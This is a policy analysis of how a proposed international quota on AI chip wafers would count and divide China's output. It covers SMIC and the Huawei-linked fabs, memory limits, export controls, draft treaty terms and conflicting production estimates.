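# China's share of a global cap on AI chip production: SMIC, the Huawei-linked fabs and Beijing's terms for joining

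## What a wafer quota is and who makes AI chips in China

A wafer quota is a limit on the number of silicon wafers that chip plants may turn into artificial intelligence (AI) chips in a given period, with a rule that divides the total among producers. No government has adopted one. It is one of a number of proposals for governing AI through its hardware. Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, and the few plants that can make the best of those chips are too large and expensive to hide easily. A limit on production would slow the growth of the world's AI computing power regardless of how the chips were later used.

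*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips in AI hardware, and argues that no agreement could work without both the United States and China. China has its own AI chip industry, but the United States and its allies have for years withheld chipmaking machines and memory chips it needs. China's current output is therefore partly a result of those restrictions, and a quota based on it would carry their effect into the agreement.

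### From wafer to AI chip

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across in modern plants, or fabs. The fab builds circuits on the wafer's surface layer by layer, in hundreds of steps that take months. For each layer, machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it through a mask (a step called lithography) and etch away the unwanted material. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles, called dies, which a saw cuts apart.

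Engineers measure a fab's size in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that enter the line. Installed capacity is the most wafers the line could process with its current equipment, and output is what it produces in a given period. A fab that is still tuning a new process or is short of orders may have a large capacity but a small output.

Some dies on every wafer fail, and yield is the fraction that work. For a die of area A on a wafer of diameter d, a standard estimate of the number of whole dies is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where the second term removes the partial dies at the edge. An AI die can reach about 800 mm², close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and about 64 of them fit on a 300 mm wafer. The simplest model of yield is Y = e^(−AD), where D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre,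 45 percent of these large dies work, or about 29 per wafer. At 0.2 defects, only 20 percent work, or about 13 per wafer. At the same two defect rates, only 10 and 18 percent of phone-sized dies of 100 mm² would fail. These rates are illustrations, not estimates of any Chinese line, and manufacturers do better than the model by switching off the faulty part of a die and selling it as a slower chip. But because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, a fab that makes phone processors acceptably may still struggle with AI chips.

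To make an AI chip, a packaging plant mounts one or more working logic dies, which do the calculating, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a very densely wired base. Each HBM stack consists of ordinary memory dies and feeds data to the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy. A shortage of memory or packaging therefore limits the number of finished chips even when the fab has spare working logic dies.

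Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing processes with a name such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The numbers once described a measured length on the chip but no longer do. A smaller number roughly means more transistors per square millimetre, and so more computing power from the same area of silicon. Labels from different companies are not exactly comparable. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, calls its most advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3 instead.

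China is weakest in lithography. The older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The newer one, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), uses 13.5 nm light and can draw much finer lines in one pass, but China cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC apparently makes up for this by exposing the same layer several times through different masks, whose patterns combine into one finer pattern. According to *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*, an article in the Czech technology publication Cnews.cz, SMIC probably uses at least four exposures for the finest layers, so a wafer occupies the machine at least four times as long at that step. SMIC can still make advanced wafers, but each one takes machine time that could have gone to several simpler ones.

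SMIC's chips are more advanced than the label "DUV" might suggest, but it is hard to say which process generation they belong to. Cnews.cz reports on a microscope study by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, with a partner called High Yield, of a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made on N+3. The closest spacing of its metal wires was 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm the analysts saw in a processor made on Intel's newest process, 18A. But its estimated transistor density, 113.4 million per square millimetre, was only slightly above that of TSMC's 6 nm process. The Turkish daily Yeni Akit's *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung'un ardından üçüncü sırada* puts N+3 in the 5 nm class and says Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made on N+2, in the 7 nm class. Yeni Akit is a weak source for this, and the density estimate suggests that "5 nm-class" overstates N+3. If negotiators tied a quota to such labels,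 they would have to argue over the labels before they could discuss the numbers.

### The Chinese producers

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts its share of world foundry revenue at 5.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 percent for Samsung, according to TrendForce figures. That share would be a poor guide to an AI quota because it covers every kind of chip SMIC sells. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that Chinese foundries have full plants, higher prices and profits in older processes, largely from Chinese customers, but are still behind in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and leading-edge processes. SMIC matters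 for AI chips because it is China's only foundry in the 7 nm class, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

Hua Hong, a state-owned group in Shanghai, is the other large Chinese foundry. It mostly uses older processes to make products such as power chips and microcontrollers. Its Huali unit makes logic chips and is the part of the group closest to advanced production. By James's description, neither is a 7 nm-class producer, so under a quota they would be possible entrants. If either opened a 7 nm-class line, a share for China would no longer be the same as a share for SMIC.

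Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company, designs the Ascend chips, and reports link it to several plants outside SMIC through ownership, finance or technical support. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, cites experts who say that Huawei made its Ascend chips at Chinese fabs that the US authorities knew about but left off their trade blacklist. This is hard to square with James's "only". Part of the difference may be a matter of definition, since a fab that works for Huawei alone is not a foundry in the usual sense. But if such plants produce AI dies in quantity, SMIC's published accounts leave out part of the output that a quota would have to count.

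CXMT, short for ChangXin Memory Technologies, is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory used to build HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) lists three CXMT fabs in Hefei and Beijing, each able to process around 100,000 wafers a month, and plants under construction or in negotiation that could take the total past 600,000. These figures come largely from anonymous reporting. No Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume. CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project, although HBM3E, a recent generation, is reportedly in an early production run at the company. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer.

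China's AI chip designers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Hygon and MetaX, own no 7 nm-class fabs under their own names and compete for SMIC's lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 companies competing for this capacity and consider it a more immediate constraint on China than the ability to design chips. The designers' plans assume that this capacity will grow. The state-run Global Times reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* that Huawei has moved its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and promises yearly upgrades through 2029. The article also reports MetaX's claim that its C600 chip, in mass production since May 2026, is made with an entirely domestic process. A quota on Chinese wafers would in practice force Beijing to decide which of these companies went without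 wafers.

### How export controls shaped the industry

In 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of these machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government did not license the export, and the machine never arrived. SMIC has since made all its advanced logic chips with DUV machines.

Washington then restricted individual companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and suppliers need a licence to ship controlled goods to them. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the list in 2019. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS extended its rules to any firm in the world that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. That cut Huawei off from TSMC and left SMIC as its obvious supplier. BIS added SMIC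 to the list in December 2020.

In October 2022 the United States moved from restricting particular companies to restricting technologies, when BIS limited the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that fell just below the limits, and in 2023 BIS rewrote the limits around a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. The United States also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, the other main producers of chip equipment, to bring their controls closer to its own. In December 2024 it extended its controls to HBM, so that China could no longer legally buy foreign memory for AI chips, and to more production equipment and 140 more Chinese entities. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are still barred from selling HBM to China.

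China's installed chipmaking capacity includes machines that export controls were meant to keep out, and nobody outside the country has a full inventory of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither CXMT nor the fabs that experts had linked to Ascend were on the Entity List, so they could buy American equipment more freely than Huawei or SMIC. Some of the Chinese firms that BIS listed in September 2025 were accused of passing controlled machines on to SMIC. Chinese companies may also have stockpiled equipment and chips while new rules were being prepared.

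Since 2025 the US has tightened and then loosened its rules on selling finished chips to China. The second Trump administration first required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and in August 2025 approved its sale on condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in that policy and noted that China had ordered few H200s, Mint reported.

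The rule of November 2026 closes other routes around the restrictions, including what BIS (2026) calls "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI chips, at 15,824 units each. The rule also leaves foreign foundries and packaging firms with fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad.

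Chinese companies that can no longer rent foreign computing power on a large scale, or use a foreign foundry, have more reason to want SMIC to make their chips, though looser restrictions on Nvidia's chips weaken that incentive. None of these changes has given China EUV machines or foreign HBM, and the restrictions on these most directly limit how many AI chips it can make.

### What the draft agreements would do to chip production

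The most detailed published text is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They want to stop anyone from building an AI far beyond human ability, and most of the draft concerns limits on training such systems. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

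Under Article VI, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the fabrication of its logic dies and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly until it was installed in a declared data centre. A plant without such tracking would have to stop producing AI chips until the technical body was satisfied. In China, this would affect the Huawei-linked fabs first, because Beijing would have to declare them before they could lawfully keep operating.

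Paragraph 7 of the article comes closest to a quota. It would allow the Council to limit the total annual production of AI chips, while leaving enough to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". The limit is meant to stop a country from building up so much capacity that it could leave the agreement and race ahead. It would apply to chips, not wafers, and paragraph 7 contains no formula for dividing the total. Because the Council acts by consensus, either China or the United States could veto any limit.

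Other provisions would affect China's position even without a numbered share. Parties could sell one another AI chips with a presumption of approval, but a transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, after an assessment of the risk that the recipient might divert it or withdraw. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because chips last a few years while a fab produces them for many, and they are especially worried about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain and then leaves. Article VIII would restrict research into better fabrication of AI chips and into more efficient designs. These terms would apply to every party, but a country that is behind when they take effect would stay behind. Taiwan makes shares harder to set, since most of the output is there and Beijing claims the island. The draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound without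 formally joining, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools that a halt would need, including fab inspections to confirm, for example, that fabs make no more than a maximum number of chips. It rates the technological readiness of these inspections, which a quota would require, as medium. The verifiable shutdown of a fab, which satellites and electricity readings can confirm, rates high. The paper also outlines a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for such a treaty, likewise describes a ban on all new AI chips as the fallback if monitoring proved infeasible, though the ban would also prevent the useful work those chips could have done.

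Under a moratorium every producer's allowance is zero, so there are no shares to divide, although the existing gap in installed chips would remain. Any higher cap has to be divided among producers, but neither the production article of the 2025 draft nor the paper on halting gives China a numerical share or a ratio to the other producers. The draft leaves the division to a council on which Washington and Beijing each hold a veto.

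The two governments would therefore have to agree on a baseline, the quantity and period used to calculate China's quota. They could freeze China's share of world output at its level when the agreement begins (a frozen share), or let its permitted output or share rise over time (growth room). A frozen share would preserve by treaty a gap that export controls helped create, while growth room would require Washington to accept an expansion it has spent years trying to prevent. It is unclear which option Beijing could accept, or what count of its present output it would agree to.

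## Wafers, chips or computing power: what the quota would count

China's share of AI chip production depends on the unit counted. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, which gives Huawei about a fifth of the two firms' combined total. But the average Nvidia chip is almost seven times as powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power, Epoch AI puts Huawei at 0.88 million and Nvidia at 23 million, so Huawei's share drops below 4 percent. Negotiators who wanted to freeze current shares could therefore set Huawei's at about 20 percent by counting chips or about 4 percent by counting computing power.

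Both shares compare two companies, not two countries. Epoch AI puts Huawei at about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese firms produce, so including the other Chinese designers would raise the Chinese total to perhaps 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Including Google's and AMD's chips would add more than that to the US total.

### What each unit would reward

Inspectors could check a quota on installed capacity by counting machines, which stay in place. But an advanced line can make phone processors as well as AI chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, report that SMIC gave only a small part of its 7 nm-class capacity to Huawei's Ascend dies, because smaller phone processors made better business sense. A capacity baseline would credit China with all of that capacity, including the part used for phone processors. It would also give every country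 a reason to install machines before the counting date.

Wafer starts are closer to actual production, but they do not measure a fab's output. A fab with a dense process and a high yield gets more computing power from each wafer, so a quota on wafer starts would at first favor TSMC. A fab with poor yields has more room to improve, and could double its working dies without starting another wafer by raising its yield from 30 to 60 percent. Inspectors would also need to know which wafers were meant for AI, since a blank wafer for a phone processor looks the same.

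If the quota counted working dies, differences in yield would not affect the comparison. But it would treat all dies alike, although Nvidia's measure about 800 mm² and those in Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, about 400 mm². Producers would respond by making their dies as large as they could. The count would also include dies in storage. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million of the simpler 910Bs. They forecast that Huawei would ship only 805,000 chips that year, some of them with dies from TSMC, because it lacked memory for the rest. On those figures, a 2025 baseline in dies would be nearly twice as generous to China as one in chips.

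The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses finished chips as its unit. A limit on their number would encourage designers to pack as much silicon and memory as possible into each package, which Nvidia does better than Huawei. What counts as a chip can also change. Nvidia announced its Rubin system in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages.

H100-equivalents come closest to measuring what an AI treaty would try to limit. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. By this measure an Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100. The older Ascend 910C cannot do this arithmetic natively, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead, and its totals imply a value of about 0.8. If a treaty's technical annex scored both chips on 8-bit work, and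 the 910C had to do that work at its 16-bit speed, the 910C would be worth about 0.4. Huawei's 2026 total would then fall by about a fifth, from 0.88 million H100-equivalents to roughly 0.71 million.

The measure also leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, so a producer at its limit would put its effort into those. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia would ship almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 but only 71 times as much memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can feed data to the logic dies. Chinese negotiators could reasonably argue that bandwidth is the fairer comparison for running finished models, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

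### How many wafers Huawei's 2026 chips need

To turn chips back into wafers, multiply the number of chips by the logic dies in each, then divide by the working dies that a wafer supplies:

W = (C × n) / (N × Y)

Here C is the number of chips, n the logic dies per chip, N the whole dies that fit on a wafer, and Y the yield. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips are 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies of about 400 mm², and 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with two of about 665 mm². A 300 mm wafer holds 143 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger, by the die-count formula given earlier.

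Suppose 30 percent of the dies of each kind work. Each wafer then supplies about 43 small working dies or 24 large ones. The 950s need 2.14 million dies, or about 50,000 wafers, and the 910Cs need 860,000 dies, or about 36,000 wafers. The total is 86,000 wafers for the year, a little over 7,000 a month.

The 30 percent is an assumption, and the answer moves a great deal with it:

| Assumption | Wafers a month |
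|---|---|
| 20% of both dies work | 10,700 |
| 30% of both dies work | 7,100 |
| 50% of both dies work | 4,300 |
| 70% of both dies work | 3,100 |
| 30% of the large dies work, and the small dies have the same defect density (48% work) | 5,600 |
| 30% of the small dies work, and the large dies have the same defect density (14% work) | 10,800 |
| 30% of both work, and all 910C dies come from TSMC | 4,200 |
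| 30% of both work, and packaging ruins one chip in five | 8,900 |

The two dies are unlikely to have the same yield, because in the exponential yield model larger dies always do worse on the same line. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work, which implies only 12 percent for an 800 mm² die. The same defect density gives yields of 35 percent for the 950's dies and 18 percent for the 910C's, which raises the requirement to about 8,600 wafers a month. However, the 70 percent assumption is no better established than the 30 percent one.

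At that defect density, a wafer of 665 mm² dies yields about 9,400 mm² of working silicon, and a wafer of 400 mm² dies yields about 20,200 mm². Epoch AI thinks this difference is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies as it came to depend on SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way for Chinese designers to reach reasonable yields. A wafer quota would strengthen the incentive to use smaller dies, because wafers would be scarcer.

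The origin of the 910C's dies matters as much as yield. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. In September 2025 they expected that stock to run out within nine months. Epoch AI models it as used up in 2026. SMIC needed to start only about 4,200 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips if the stock supplied all of that year's 910Cs, but more than 7,000 if it supplied none. Negotiators would have to decide whether a Chinese chip with a Taiwanese die counts against China's allowance, Taiwan's, or neither, since TSMC processed the wafer long before the agreement.

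The calculation omits what look like separate input-output dies, visible beside the two compute dies in a purported photograph of one version of the 950. Those dies need wafers too, perhaps from an older process. The calculation also assumes SMIC started all the wafers for the year's chips in that same year, although production takes months.

Patel and colleagues provide a rough outside check on the assumed 30 percent yield. They call SMIC's 7 nm-class yields poor, and write that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, which they conservatively put at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. At a 30 percent yield, a million 910C dies a year would take about 3,500 wafers a month, or 8 percent of that capacity, which is consistent with the assumption but does not confirm it. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be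 enough for millions of Ascend dies per month, which cannot be right, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of that size even if every one works. They probably meant per year.

### Huawei's share in each unit

The same method gives a rough wafer count for Nvidia. Most of its 2026 chips carry two dies of about 800 mm² each. At 64 dies per wafer and an assumed yield of 70 percent, 5.9 million chips need about 263,000 wafers.

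| Unit | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 | Huawei's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, at assumed yields of 30% and 70% | 86,000 | 263,000 | 25% |
| Working logic dies | 3.0 million | 11.8 million | 20% |
| Finished chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 20% |
| Area of working logic dies | 1,430 m² | 9,440 m² | 13% |
| H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 4% |

The chip and H100-equivalent rows are Epoch AI's estimates, and the others follow from its chip counts and the die sizes and yields above. The wafer row is the least certain. Huawei's share of wafers would be 16 percent if TSMC had made all the 910C dies, and 33 percent if SMIC's yields matched the worst row of the earlier table.

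Huawei's share is largest when counted in wafers, because its factories have poor yields and every failed die adds to the number of wafers it needs. On these assumptions, a Chinese wafer provides about 10 H100-equivalents and an Nvidia wafer about 87. China could therefore hold a quarter of a wafer quota and still make only about 4% of the computing power. For the opening baseline, Beijing would do better to ask for a count in wafers and Washington for one in H100-equivalents. Their interests might later reverse. A wafer quota would let China keep any gains from better yields, while a quota in H100-equivalents would count those gains against it.

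### Why memory limits Huawei before wafers do

Epoch AI reached its figure of 1.5 million chips by adding up how many each source of memory could support, rather than by starting from SMIC's capacity. Half of the total, 750,000 chips, are Ascend 950PRs, which it believes use a memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power kind found in phones. Another 430,000 are Ascend 910Cs, which use HBM that Chinese firms bought from Samsung before the American ban or smuggled in during 2025. The remaining 320,000 are Ascend 950DTs. Of these, 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026, and 240,000, about one in six of all the chips, use Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller producer in Wuhan.

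Patel and colleagues count a foreign stock of 13 million memory stacks, 7 million of which Samsung sent in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the American ban. The full 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. The smuggling figure is much less certain. It is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, converted into memory at an assumed price, and Epoch AI itself calls it speculative.

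Chinese production has not yet filled the gap. In October 2026, CXMT planned to start making HBM3E within two months, with a yield of only 20 to 30 percent against about 70 percent at SK hynix, according to a Reuters report summarised by Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. Tom's Hardware adds that the CXMT memory performed more like SK hynix's previous generation in tests. Huawei will also have to share CXMT's memory with other chip designers. The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head among those testing it.

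Given these reports, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic. Those chips would need 960,000 HBM stacks in a year when CXMT was mostly sending out samples, and Tom's Hardware found no confirmed HBM production at XMC. Without those chips, Huawei's total would be about 1.26 million.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They had considered chips with slower memory but thought them unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei built such a chip, the 950PR, for the stage in which a model reads its input, which needs more arithmetic and less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. The 950PR accounts for most of the difference between the Patel prediction and Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million.

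But it is not certain that the 950PR lacks HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that the card based on it carries 112 GB of HBM. Epoch AI infers that the chip has none, because its bandwidth is only half that of the 910C and the memory in the purported photograph sits too far from the compute dies. Epoch AI also allows that CXMT may have designed something in between. The low bandwidth makes Epoch AI's inference more plausible than the Tom's Hardware report. If the inference is wrong, Huawei has a source of HBM that the model leaves out, and memory limits Huawei less than the model implies.

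If memory is the limit, a wafer quota might have no immediate effect on the number of chips Huawei finishes. Estimates of SMIC's capacity disagree, but Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026. The highest wafer requirement in the table of yields is under a fifth of that. Even a quota as low as 7,000 a month would mainly stop SMIC from making dies for which Huawei had no memory. That could still matter to the other parties, because dies can be stored, and a country with a large stockpile could finish chips quickly once memory arrived.

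A cap that counted every wafer that becomes part of an AI chip, including memory wafers, would multiply China's count and would limit HBM, the part that is actually scarce. SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures that Epoch AI uses, that CXMT will raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. The later figure is about four times the number of logic wafers in the 30 percent case.

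Some evidence suggests that logic is a tighter limit than memory. The smaller of the 15 designers that Liang and Li counted may well run short of SMIC's wafers while Huawei runs short of memory. Epoch AI says its figures become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs out first, and that Huawei could shift the limit towards SMIC by designing chips with less memory for each unit of computing power. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun expects AI memory supply and demand to roughly balance after mid-2028, while computing chips may stay scarce, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*. Zhao has a commercial interest in that forecast, but if he is right, a wafer quota that had little effect in its first year could become the main limit on China within two or three years.

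### Whether SMIC's N+3 process is 7 nm or 5 nm

An agreement must also say which wafers it covers. A process label such as "5 nm-class and below" would be the simplest rule to write but an unreliable one, as SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, shows. SMIC published no roadmap that mentioned a 5 nm or 6 nm process. Before anyone had taken apart the Kirin 9030, the first phone processor known to use N+3, observers guessed that it was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved version of N+2.

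The firms that have since measured SMIC's N+3 process put it in the 7 nm class. TechInsights, which dismantles chips to study how they were made, calls it a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) and finds it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5 nm processes. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), the microscope study that Cnews.cz reported on, describes N+3 as SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process and estimates that SMIC would need a further process, N+4, to match TSMC's 5 nm. Lee (2026) also uses "7nm-class" in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*.

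The 5 nm label has weaker support. Yeni Akit gives no measurements for it, and Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm process in one place and a "5–7 nm equivalent" in another. The measurements justify "7 nm-class", but a negotiator who preferred the 5 nm label could find a source for it.

Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the Ascend 950's compute dies on N+3. If a quota began at 5 nm and the parties accepted the measured label, Huawei's entire 2026 output would fall outside it, while Nvidia's Rubin chips, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process, would count in full. A quota that began at 7 nm would cover the Ascends, but it would also cover Huawei's phone processors unless it applied only to AI chips.

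Transistor density would be a firmer test than a label if the agreement specified how to calculate it. Ahmad and Wagner use a weighted average of the densities of a small logic gate (60 percent) and a larger storage circuit (40 percent). A threshold of 100 million transistors per square millimetre by that measure would include N+3, at about 113 million. It would probably exclude N+2, whose published cell dimensions imply about 93 million, so Huawei could avoid the quota by going back one generation and accepting weaker chips.

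The density threshold would also have to apply to each layer of silicon separately. Huawei has begun to stack two layers of logic in its phone processors, and it quotes density per unit of the chip's footprint. That gives 238 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2026 phone chip, although neither layer is nearly that dense. A wafer count handles stacking better because each layer uses wafer area.

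TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* lists measurements that could replace a process label: the spacing of transistor fins, gates and wires at every level, and the lithography used for each layer. Analysts can take these measurements only from chips they have managed to buy, and an AI processor shipped directly from the packaging plant to a Chinese data centre may never reach a foreign laboratory. To classify a new process before its chips were in use, inspectors would need SMIC's process data, which the company has strong commercial and political reasons to withhold.

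## How much China produces and why the estimates disagree

Estimates of China's advanced wafer production around the start of 2026 run from fewer than 20,000 wafers a month to about 50,000. Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 run from 200,000 to more than 800,000. Part of this spread arises because the sources count different things. The rest comes from disagreement, mainly about how much of its advanced capacity SMIC uses and how many dies it has made for Huawei.

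Analysts most often cite the wafer figures of Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, whose conservative forecast is that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. In a March 2025 report, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited industry sources who said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, according to Zafar's summary in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

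In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a much lower figure. Its sources put current production at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month and described a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Some of the sources spoke of another 500,000 by 2030. More recently, heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reported that the Hua Hong group can now make 7 nm-class chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

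Other estimates count finished chips. In *Back to the Future*, the research firm Rhodium Group reports that internal US government sources put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 Ascends, while others projected 700,000 or more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists the public estimates and adds two scenarios of his own.

| Date | Source | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
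|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | CSIS, in Zafar | 50,000 wafers a month by end of 2025 (target) | SMIC, 7 nm | Industry interviews |
| Sept 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 45,000 wafers a month at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's installed capacity at 7 nm and below, for all products | Industry model |
| Feb 2026 | Nikkei, in TrendForce | Under 20,000 wafers a month; targets of 100,000 in one to two years and 500,000 more by 2030 | China's output at 7 nm and 5 nm class; the 2030 target is for capacity | Unnamed sources |
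| Early 2026 | UBS, in Tom's Hardware | 30,000–50,000 wafers a month in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026; target of 150,000–160,000 by end of 2027 | "Advanced" fabs of several companies, perhaps everything from 28 nm down | Industry discussions |
| 2026 | heise online | Several thousand wafers a month by end of 2026 | Hua Hong, 7 nm class | Press report |
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department, in McGuire | 200,000 chips in 2025 | AI chips made by China | Official assessment |
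| Mid-2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, in McGuire | 300,000–400,000 chips in 2025 | Huawei's AI chips | Interviews |
| July 2025 | Others, in Rhodium Group | 700,000 or more chips in 2025 | Ascends, including those with TSMC dies | Projections |
| Sept 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips in 2025 | Ascends shipped, with dies from SMIC or TSMC | Model of dies and memory |
| Dec 2025 | McGuire | 400,000 or 800,000 chips in 2025; 1 or 2 million in 2026 | Huawei's AI chips | Two scenarios |
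| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 chips in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 | Ascends | Memory supply |

None of the figures in the table comes from counting wafers inside a fab, and several are plans. Some of the analysts take a side in the American debate on export controls. McGuire cites Huawei's low output to argue that the controls work and should stay. Patel and colleagues credit China with far more logic dies and conclude that Washington should tighten its controls on memory.

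### How analysts arrive at the figures

Analysts can estimate capacity by counting machines, because a production line can process no more wafers than its scarcest machines allow. Suppose, for illustration, that a DUV scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs for 600 hours a month, making 120,000 exposures. If each advanced wafer needs 60 exposures on this type of scanner, one scanner supports 2,000 wafers a month, and a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month takes about 23 scanners. If each wafer needs 80 exposures, the same 23 scanners support only 34,500. Outsiders do not know SMIC's real exposure counts, and its move from N+2 to N+3 has probably raised them.

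It is also hard to tell which fab has the machines. Patel and colleagues count $7.3 billion of chip equipment purchases by Huawei in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost nothing. But the buyer may not be the final user. According to the CSIS sources, the Chinese firms SiEn and Pensun told American suppliers that they would use certain machines only for chips less advanced than 14 nm, then sold equipment to SMIC in a deal completed in early 2025. A machine's type also doesn't show whether it is used for advanced chips. ASML's NXT:1980 scanners, which may still go to China and even to some SMIC sites, can do 7 nm-class work, according to Patel and colleagues.

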